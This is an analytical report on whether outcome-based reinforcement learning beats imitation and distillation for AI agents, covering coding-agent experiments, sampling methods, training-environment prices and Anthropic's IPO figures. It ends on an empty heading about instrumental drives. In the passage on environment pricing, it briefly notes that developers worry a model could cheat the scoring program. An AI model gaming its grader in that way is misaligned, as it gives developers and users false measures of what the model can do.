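| Model | Training | Score with 32,000 tokens | Score with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Starting model for the next three | 24.4% | |
| SkyRL-Agent | Outcome training | 39.4% | |
| DeepSWE | Outcome training | 42.2% | |
| SERA-32B | Imitation | 49.5% | 54.2% |
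| Devstral-Small-2 | Includes outcome training | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | SERA-32B's teacher | 60.8% | |

Imitation beat two attempts at outcome training that started from the same model. Both attempts skipped the initial imitation stage that Song and colleagues used, so they are fairly weak baselines. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method, SERA, can match SkyRL-Agent's score of about 39 percent at one twenty-sixth of the cost. They derived this ratio from curves fitted to their own results, and it applies at that score, which is well below SERA's best. The estimate includes the cost of running the teacher and training the student, but not what another company paid to train the teacher.

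SERA-32B matched Devstral-Small-2 at the shorter limit and fell 5 points behind at the longer one. With 256,000 tokens, Devstral-Small-2 reached 68.0 percent. SERA-32B had never trained on more than 32,000 tokens at a time and had no outcome training. Either or both could explain the gap. SERA-32B could also get stuck rechecking correct edits when the format of its tools differed from the training logs.

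Many companies only need an agent for their own software. For about $1,300, the team trained separate versions on 8,000 logs each from three large projects. The version for Django, a web framework, fixed 52.2 percent of that project's bugs, while its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, fixed 51.2 percent. The SymPy version scored 51.1 percent to the teacher's 48.9, and the Sphinx version scored 37.1 percent to the teacher's 43.5. The leads on Django and SymPy are small enough to be noise, but for such a company, matching a model more than three times the size is probably good enough.

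### Sampling harder from a pretrained model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changed only how a model picks its answer. It used no rewards, no further training and, unlike SERA, no teacher.

A language model gives every possible answer $x$ a probability $p(x)$. On reasoning problems, the answers it finds more probable tend to be right more often. The power distribution exaggerates those differences:

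$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Karan and Du mostly used an $\alpha$ of 4, which makes that answer 16 times as likely.

A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, applies the same exponent to each token separately. Karan and Du use a tiny example to show that this gives a different result. The model writes two tokens, each either a or b. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" 0.25 each, and "aa" zero. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) With $\alpha = 2$, the first token is chosen as follows:

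| Method | Weight on a | Weight on b | Chance of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 44% |
| Low temperature | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.50² = 0.250 | 39% |
| Power distribution | 0² + 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | 56% |

Low temperature favors b because b has two possible continuations, although both are mediocre. The power distribution favors a, which leads to the single most probable answer.

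Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible long answers, so Karan and Du use an old statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

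where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current version is $x$. The impossible sum cancels out of the ratio. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, the standard outcome-training method, on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and hard science questions (GPQA). Each score is the percentage of problems solved when the model gives a single final answer.

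| Model | Test | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
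| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so MATH500 is the fairest test. The two Qwen models came within 4 points of their outcome-trained versions on it. The programming scores are less informative, since a developer who wanted a programming model would have rewarded it for programming. Outcome training hardly improved Phi's mathematics and made its programming worse, so Phi's results mostly reflect a training run that went badly. Low temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score.

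Because no teacher was involved, this is good evidence that imitation can nearly match outcome training at a fixed level. But that level is modest, set by a short training run on a small model.

The method is also expensive to use. If an answer has $T$ tokens, the block size is $B$ and each block gets $N$ rewrites, the model generates about

$$\frac{N\,T}{4B} = \frac{10 \times 679}{4 \times 192} \approx 8.84$$

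times as many tokens as usual, and it does so for every question. Outcome training costs a lot once and little afterward. One pass through the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 8 attempts at each, takes 60,000 answers. Power sampling adds the equivalent of 7.84 answers to each question, so it has used up the same number of tokens after about 7,650 questions. A real training run makes several passes and must also update the model. Even if that made it a hundred times more expensive, it would pay for itself after 765,000 questions, which a popular product could receive in a day. A company could therefore have good reason to choose outcome training for a task on which sampling suffices, as the economic claim predicts.

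### Do pretrained models already have the answers?

Karan and Du's results make sense if outcome training mainly raises the probability of answers that a model could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this view using pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

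$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems. After outcome training, it has a 90 percent chance of solving six of them and no chance of solving the other four. With one attempt per problem, the outcome-trained model solves an average of 54 percent, compared with 5 percent for the pretrained model. With 100 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves an average of 99.4 percent, while the outcome-trained model can solve at most 60 percent.

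Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model. The outcome-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its outcome-trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell.

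A model with hundreds of attempts might get a numerical answer right by guessing. To check, the researchers read the pretrained model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by correct reasoning. The pattern also held for programs that must pass a set of tests, which are much harder to guess.

The opposing evidence comes from longer and more varied training. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the original model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. Cursor reported that both the average score and the best of K attempts rose throughout Composer 2's reinforcement-learning stage, and concluded that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues had suggested that their result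 might change with more training and with practice at acting over many steps, both of which Composer 2 had.

Cursor's evidence shows that Composer 2 improved on single attempts without lowering its best-of-K score. But the rise in that score doesn't rule out that the starting model would catch up with more attempts, because in Yue and colleagues' curves the outcome-trained model also leads until k is fairly large.

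### Eight attempts and a selector

A correct answer among 256 is of little use to a customer who cannot tell which one it is. Picking it out is easier in software, because a program can sort good patches from bad ones. Song and colleagues had their models try to fix each bug eight times and used another model, SWE-World, to choose a patch. SWE-World predicts the test report from the changed code and the tests, without running anything.

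| 32-billion-parameter model | One attempt | Eight attempts and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.8% | 70.2% |
| After imitation and outcome training | 61.4% | 70.8% |

With outcome training, the coder fixed 18 more of the 500 bugs on single attempts, but only 3 more when a selector chose among eight attempts. A buyer willing to pay for eight attempts would barely notice the difference. The process still depended on real outcomes, because SWE-World had learned to predict test reports from records of real ones, so the developer had moved the learning about success and failure from the coder to the selector.

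The gain on single attempts is fairly uncertain. Shen and colleagues repeated SERA experiments with different random seeds and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points across 78 experimental conditions. If Song and colleagues' scores vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and their 3.6-point gain is roughly twice that. The gain is probably real, but it could easily be as small as 1 point or as large as 6.

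Leaving out bugs that the teachers always or never fixed during the copying stage also raised the imitator's score by 3.6 points, from 54.2 to 57.8 percent. This filter relies on test results too, but it requires no reinforcement learning on the student.

The outcome-trained model also worked longer, often using 120 to 140 of its 150 permitted steps, and ran more commands and made more edits. The researchers later gave it better tools for navigating code and trained it to imitate more teacher logs. These changes cut its input by 24 percent and its output by 16 percent without further outcome training, and its score stayed almost the same (61.0 percent).

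### When rewards produce something new

Commercial models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure whether a strategy is new to them. Several studies in 2026 avoided this problem by controlling what the model had learned beforehand.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle about rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". They pretrained the model only on single steps like these, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

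The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After outcome training, it could solve problems from those groups within 16 attempts. It had invented valid shortcuts and kept reusing them, although nobody had shown it any and the reward did not check whether the intermediate steps were valid.

Another copy of the model learned only from its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then stalled, partly because it picked up many invalid steps. The reason lies in what each method does with failures. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem, of which $n$ succeed, and some habit appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO encourages the habit in proportion to

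$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid step appears in 1 of 2 successful attempts and 5 of 6 failed ones, GRPO discourages it because the difference between those shares is negative (0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33). A model trained to copy only the successes gets no signal from the 5 failures, so it learns the step along with the rest of the successful attempt.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplify logic circuits. The four hardest groups had 40 problems each and again needed shortcuts. Before outcome training, the model rarely solved any of these problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four groups, respectively, within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

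Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that outcome training produced no new strategies. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with disguised numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One copy of the model imitated solutions that worked forward, one imitated solutions that worked backward, and one imitated both. All three then had outcome training on longer problems. The first two leveled off at about 60 and 50 percent accuracy, and neither discovered the other method. The third passed 95 percent by learning which method suited which problem.

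*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain the difference. Qu taught three small models to rotate a five-digit number and to add 3 to its first digit, then rewarded them for doing both in sequence. Starting from 41270, the rotation gives 12704 and the addition gives 42704. Before outcome training, the models did each operation almost perfectly but never solved a held-out combination. Afterward, two were still at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, had risen to 48 percent. Its logs recorded that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by chance, which gave the rewards something to reinforce.

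Outcome training can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model was able to invent shortcuts because it already chained the right steps together and most of its training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts. The model that had learned only to work forward presumably never happened to work backward, so outcome training could not reinforce working backward.

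Developers can use imitation to supply the missing successes, which sometimes makes outcome training almost unnecessary. After training on 300 examples of complete solutions, Gemma-3-1B solved 96.0 percent of the combinations, and outcome training added only 3 points. But on the same task, with the same examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 19.2 percent, and outcome training raised that to 86.8 percent.

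### A teacher that grades every word

An ordinary imitator learns only from situations its teacher got into. On-policy distillation has the student write its own attempts, while the teacher grades every token. In a common version, training reduces the average over the student's attempts of

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for each token it wrote and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05 adds 2.3 to the sum, so the student learns to write it less often. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 worked in a similar way.

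Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as a combination of reinforcement learning, in which the student practices on its own attempts, and fine-tuning, in which it gets feedback on every token. That denser feedback avoids the thin signal that Ord criticized. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model trained this way reached 70 percent on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The GPU-hour figures probably come from an earlier experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team, whose recipe the lab was following, so the saving and the score may belong to different runs. The figures also exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

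DeepSeek has since replaced a whole stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, as quoted by the computing company VESSL AI, this is the main way of merging the abilities of several expert models into one. If those experts learned from rewards, as seems likely, DeepSeek moved part of its outcome training to an earlier stage rather than giving it up.

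Training a student model on its own attempts, called on-policy distillation, may matter less than its advocates think. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared it with off-policy distillation under matched conditions. On-policy training sometimes helped with harder tasks, but the learning rate and the exact form of the loss explained much more of the variation. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 2,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for long agent tasks, where early mistakes have more time to compound.

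### Where the teacher's skill came from

Apart from power sampling, the best imitation results here depended on a teacher model, and the teachers had very likely been trained on rewards. GLM-4.6 was the teacher for both SERA-32B and the model from Song and colleagues. Like GLM-4.5-Air, it writes out its reasoning before it acts, which developers since o1 have trained models to do mainly through reinforcement learning.

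Most of the students' gains came from that reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed it from GLM-4.5-Air's logs and left only the actions, the student's score fell from 41.0 to 23.0 percent, slightly below the starting model's 24.4 percent before training. A student of GLM-4.5-Air also scored about as well as a student of the stronger GLM-4.6 until the number of examples grew large, and then leveled off at 46.6 percent.

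*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested more directly whether the teacher's own training matters. For two small models, it compared a teacher that had the same kind of training as the student with one that had additional reinforcement learning. Students improved under the teacher with additional reinforcement learning, even when the training set contained only problems that teacher got wrong, but did not improve under the other teacher, even on problems it always got right. Since correct answers don't explain the improvement, the students seem to have picked up something that reinforcement learning had changed in how the teacher writes. They might pick up other traits of the teacher in the same way.

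Yue and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Outcome training on a small model had not achieved this. But R1 was far larger than the student and had also learned from rewards, so the student's new abilities could have come from R1's size or its reward training.

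A model trained on outcomes is not necessarily a good teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher, a Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO, improved its student the least, apparently because its reasoning was too different from the student's for the student to learn from. Students of weaker teachers improved quickly but plateaued early. A company that wants to copy a leading model may therefore need an intermediate teacher or a better student.

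Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher largely limits how good a student can get, though a student can slightly outdo its teacher, as theirs may have done on Django. At the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, they think reinforcement learning may be the only way to keep improving. This is close to the claim that outcome training is necessary, but it applies only to developers at the frontier. Others can train a good coding agent for a few thousand dollars, as long as some other company keeps paying for outcome training and its models remain open to copying.

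## Market evidence: what buyers and developers pay for

The companies that earn the most from agents keep paying for outcome training, even though others can copy their models cheaply. If the economic claim is right, they do it because it wins customers. Customers spend a great deal on agents, but it is harder to say whether the training method affects that spending, because their bills list tokens or monthly subscriptions, not how the developer trained the model.

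### What agents earn

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, was preliminary, so some figures may change. The company also publishes its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
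| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion |

The figures up to May are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the last two are from 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

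Most of this growth came after May 2025, when Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available. But PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's revenue at only $2.5 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. That would have been 5 to 8 percent of Anthropic's run rate in April and May, though the estimate may already have been a few months old. Much of the rest comes from companies that build products on Claude. Some of those products are also agents, so the total share from agents is higher than Claude Code's, but outsiders can't calculate it.

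In the third quarter of 2026, business users of Claude who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. The comparison is between the heaviest users of one product and the average user of another, so it exaggerates the gap between agents and chat.

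About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage fees, mostly charged by the token, and an agent that reads files and runs tests uses far more tokens than a chatbot. An agent trained only by imitation would run up a large bill too, so revenue per user mostly measures how much work people give their agents.

Buyers may soon hand over more work to agents. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released in January 2026, had spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product, which will make it even harder to separate spending on advice from spending on action. The company eventually wants to sell millions of autonomous collaborators that work on one assignment for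 weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Agents trained by imitation should struggle most with jobs of that length. If demand moves that way, buyers will have a stronger reason to care about outcome training.

There are fewer figures for OpenAI and Cursor. OpenAI's API was handling roughly 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026, according to a comparison in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That number covers all uses of the API, including agents. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or else pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor sells little besides coding agents, so the price shows how much a buyer expects such a business to be worth. But the price also covers Cursor's customers, staff and records of how programmers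 work, and people were paying for Cursor before it trained any models of its own.

### Quality, or the product around it

In the two-firm game, outcome training was profitable because customers moved to the better model. Real customers may have done the same in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), which was slow growth for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI partly because users disliked three of its models in a row, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and claims that people use less AI in summer. Each of these causes would affect the revenue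 figures in the same way.

PitchBook rates Anthropic's position in coding as very secure, mainly because companies have built Claude Code into their routines for testing and releasing software. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, but PitchBook didn't consider that lead Anthropic's main protection. If that is right, a good part of the revenue comes from the product being convenient and hard to replace. Training still contributes, because a company is unlikely to build its routines around an agent that often fails.

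OpenAI's recent history comes closer to separating the two kinds of training. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On their account, 18 months of improvement came entirely from post-training and a growing amount of reinforcement learning. If so, customers who moved to each new model in that period were paying for something other than more pretraining. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its post-training presumably included some imitation. The company also kept changing the software around the models.

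Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a developer could compete without heavy outcome training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that its post-training took less than 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining, yet Cloutier and colleagues name it alongside o3 as one of the models that advanced reasoning in 2025.

Anthropic's account of its motives is about competition, though only partly about training. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. That suggests stronger competitive pressure than the revenue figures do. But a prospectus has to list whatever might hurt investors, so a warning in it is weak evidence of what managers think is likely.

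### The price of practice

Developers' spending is better evidence than customers' spending, because developers know what they are buying. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act, and tasks with a program that scores the result. For a report published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers. A typical environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program or a booking website. A typical task is to make a table of revenue by region, which the scoring program compares with a reference answer.

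| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract, per quarter | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

The largest figure in their report comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Venture investors have given very different totals. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, less than a tenth of the amount discussed. Zhan, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, says the leading laboratories are "budgeting billions". These could all be true,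 since discussed spending, budgets and payments to outside suppliers are different things, and companies also build environments themselves. Investors in this market also have an incentive to make it look big.

The price list shows how many tasks Anthropic's planned $1 billion could buy. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a supplier, that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. At $2,000 each, the full $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion in compute. At $200 each, it would buy 5 million tasks, which would need $12 billion of compute. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's entire research compute for 2026 was projected at about $19 billion and Anthropic is the smaller company. Either Anthropic planned to buy fairly expensive tasks, or much of the money was for something else.

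On these figures, the compute usually costs more than the task, so a developer has a reason to pay for good tasks: a bad one wastes $2,400 of compute. Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about whether a model could cheat the scoring program.

Developers use the environments they buy for outcome training, but also to collect successful attempts for a model to copy. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer the second use. Large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up, while adding examples to an existing training set is easy. Another founder found it hard to say how customers split their use between the two. Still, reinforcement learning was the main use by a wide margin, and a supplier's employee estimated 10 to 20 times as many requests for it as for benchmarks.

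The change in what developers buy fits the economic claim. Demand began with mathematics and coding, and is now growing quickly for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Many people do these jobs every day, so a developer could record them and train a model to copy the recordings. Imitation should suffice here if it suffices anywhere. Developers are still paying for scored practice, although the interviews don't establish that they tried imitation and found it adequate.

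Outcome training is also spreading beyond the companies that build general models. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor told potential customers that the company sells training data for agents to Harvey, which makes legal software, and to Sierra, Cognition and Ramp.

Some of this spending is speculative, or a response to other people's speculation. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment suppliers, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They think Anthropic encourages new suppliers partly to push prices down, and partly because an active market attracts investors, whose money then subsidizes what Anthropic buys. Mayfield, a venture firm, reported that it and Wing VC had invested $40 million in one supplier, Bespoke Labs. Suppliers in such a market may charge less than the work costs them.

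The largest spending commitments are the least informative about how developers train models, because the same machines can pretrain a model, run its practice attempts or answer customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, at $900.9 billion. That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate, so the commitments depend heavily on expected growth.

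### A specialist at a tenth of the price

Outcome training can also make a cheaper product. Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5, competed mainly with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both much more general. The research firm Artificial Analysis compared them on the Coding Agent Index, a composite of coding tests, and Cursor ran its own test, CursorBench.

| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
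|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index, highest setting | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| Average cost per task on the index | $0.44 | $4.14 | |
| CursorBench, highest setting | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench, default setting | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

If the index is the percentage of tasks a model completes, then on 100 tasks Opus 4.7 would complete 4 more than Composer and cost $370 more, or about $93 for each extra success. For a company whose programmers cost $100 an hour, Opus 4.7 would be cheaper overall if each failure takes a programmer more than about an hour to fix, and Composer would be cheaper otherwise.

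A buyer who can recognize failures has a better option. It can give every task to Composer and pass only the 37 failures in 100 to Opus, at an average cost of

$$0.44 + 0.37 \times 4.14 \approx 1.97$$

dollars per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. The combination should complete at least as many tasks as Opus alone. It works only where something like an automated test shows which attempts failed, and those are also the tasks that suit outcome training best.

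Composer's advertised price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens is a little misleading, because Cursor's default is a faster version that costs six times as much. The $0.44 per task is for that faster version. Its output price of $15 is still well below the $50 that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The larger rivals have also become cheaper to use. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 did.

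Outcome training explains only part of the price difference. Moonshot's pretraining and Cursor's own imitation training also contributed, and the model needs to be good at only one kind of work. Comparing Composer 2.5 with plain Kimi K2.5 in the same software would better isolate the effect of Cursor's training, but would not separate the effect of imitation from that of rewards.

Composer shows that a company may find outcome training useful even if it isn't trying to build the best model. Composer trained in a simulation of Cursor's own software, with the same tools, and on the independent index it beat both larger models when they ran in that software. Cursor could have tried to fit the model to its software by training it to imitate logs, but it paid for reward-based training instead, and increased the number of artificial practice tasks 25-fold from one version to the next.

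### Who settles for less

Many buyers choose weaker models. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in March. Open models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens, because their tokens are much cheaper. If their average price were a tenth of OpenAI's, twice the volume would bring in a fifth of the revenue. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, but its figures leave out most use by people who have settled on Claude, because they mostly buy it elsewhere.

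For everyday questions, the loss in quality can be hard to notice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that people comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones. If they are, imitation comes close to sufficing for a popular product. The gap is wider on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge, and votes on single answers don't measure which model is better at finishing long tasks.

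Companies have begun to question their spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent said AI had cut costs by less than 10 percent. An early Anthropic investor told Axios in June that customers were starting to notice how much they were spending on Claude. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from about $47 billion that month to $81 billion by the end of October, so if many customers did switch to cheaper models, spending by others more than made up for it.

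The staff of SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier and colleagues work, are an example of buyers who don't switch to a cheaper model. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute part of this preference to Anthropic's products. They also distrust public benchmarks, because a developer can raise its score by building practice environments that resemble the test. Some outcome training may therefore improve scores more than it improves the product.

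### Copying as a strategy

A developer that can't afford to build a leading model can train its own on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets such companies approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, and the savings look enormous on some mathematics tests but much smaller across a wide range of tasks.

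Data for imitation is cheap. Developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $5 million, compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments. The copier still has to pay for its own model and training, but this is a much bigger discount than in the two-firm game, where copying cost a fifth as much as outcome training.

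Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Three US security agencies took up the complaint on September 8, 2026, naming six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and calling the copying "industrial-scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice.

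The harder dispute is over how much of China's progress it explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese companies described it as one cause among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the official's answer supports restrictions on Chinese companies and the other makes those companies look more capable.

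Independent evidence favors several causes. Epoch AI thinks developers who want a model to reason well in many environments will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel believe that Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) bought environments from the American supplier Surge, and that these played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, GLM-4.6, the teacher model for SERA's cheap coding agent, got much of its skill from Z.ai's own outcome training. Companies also learn from one another's published methods and hire one another's staff, which outsiders can mistake for distillation. Measuring the effect of the copied data would require training the same model with and without it.

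### What copying does to the leader

In the two-firm game, outcome training was still profitable if the leader kept more than 60 percent of the market after being copied. Real leaders seem to keep enough of their customers, even though copies are arriving sooner. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each period. For reasoning models, open models matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6 months. These times include every way of catching up, not just copying, and because they are based on benchmarks, they may understate how far behind the followers are.

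Anthropic's revenue run rate went from $9 billion to $47 billion over roughly the same months in which Moonshot was catching up with Opus 4.5. This was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing a model every 51 days on average, so by the time a follower matched one, customers could usually buy something newer. The whole market was also growing, which the game did not account for. Epoch AI points out that a leader can also keep its strongest model for itself or for selected customers. That makes copying harder, but the leader loses sales.

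Under these conditions, easy copying might increase outcome training, because a leader that stopped training on outcomes would soon be selling something its rivals offer for much less. The strength of that pressure depends on how many customers would leave. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that compute took 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter. At that share and October's run rate, Anthropic would have about $42 billion a year left after paying for compute. Buying $1 billion of tasks at $2,000 each and training on them would cost $2.2 billion in total, which is worth doing if Anthropic would otherwise lose more than about 5 percent of its business. If the same $1 billion bought 5 million tasks at $200 each, the total would be $13 billion and the threshold about 31 percent, more than the 20 points of market share that shifted in the game.

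## Controlled experiments: whether outcome training produces instrumental drives

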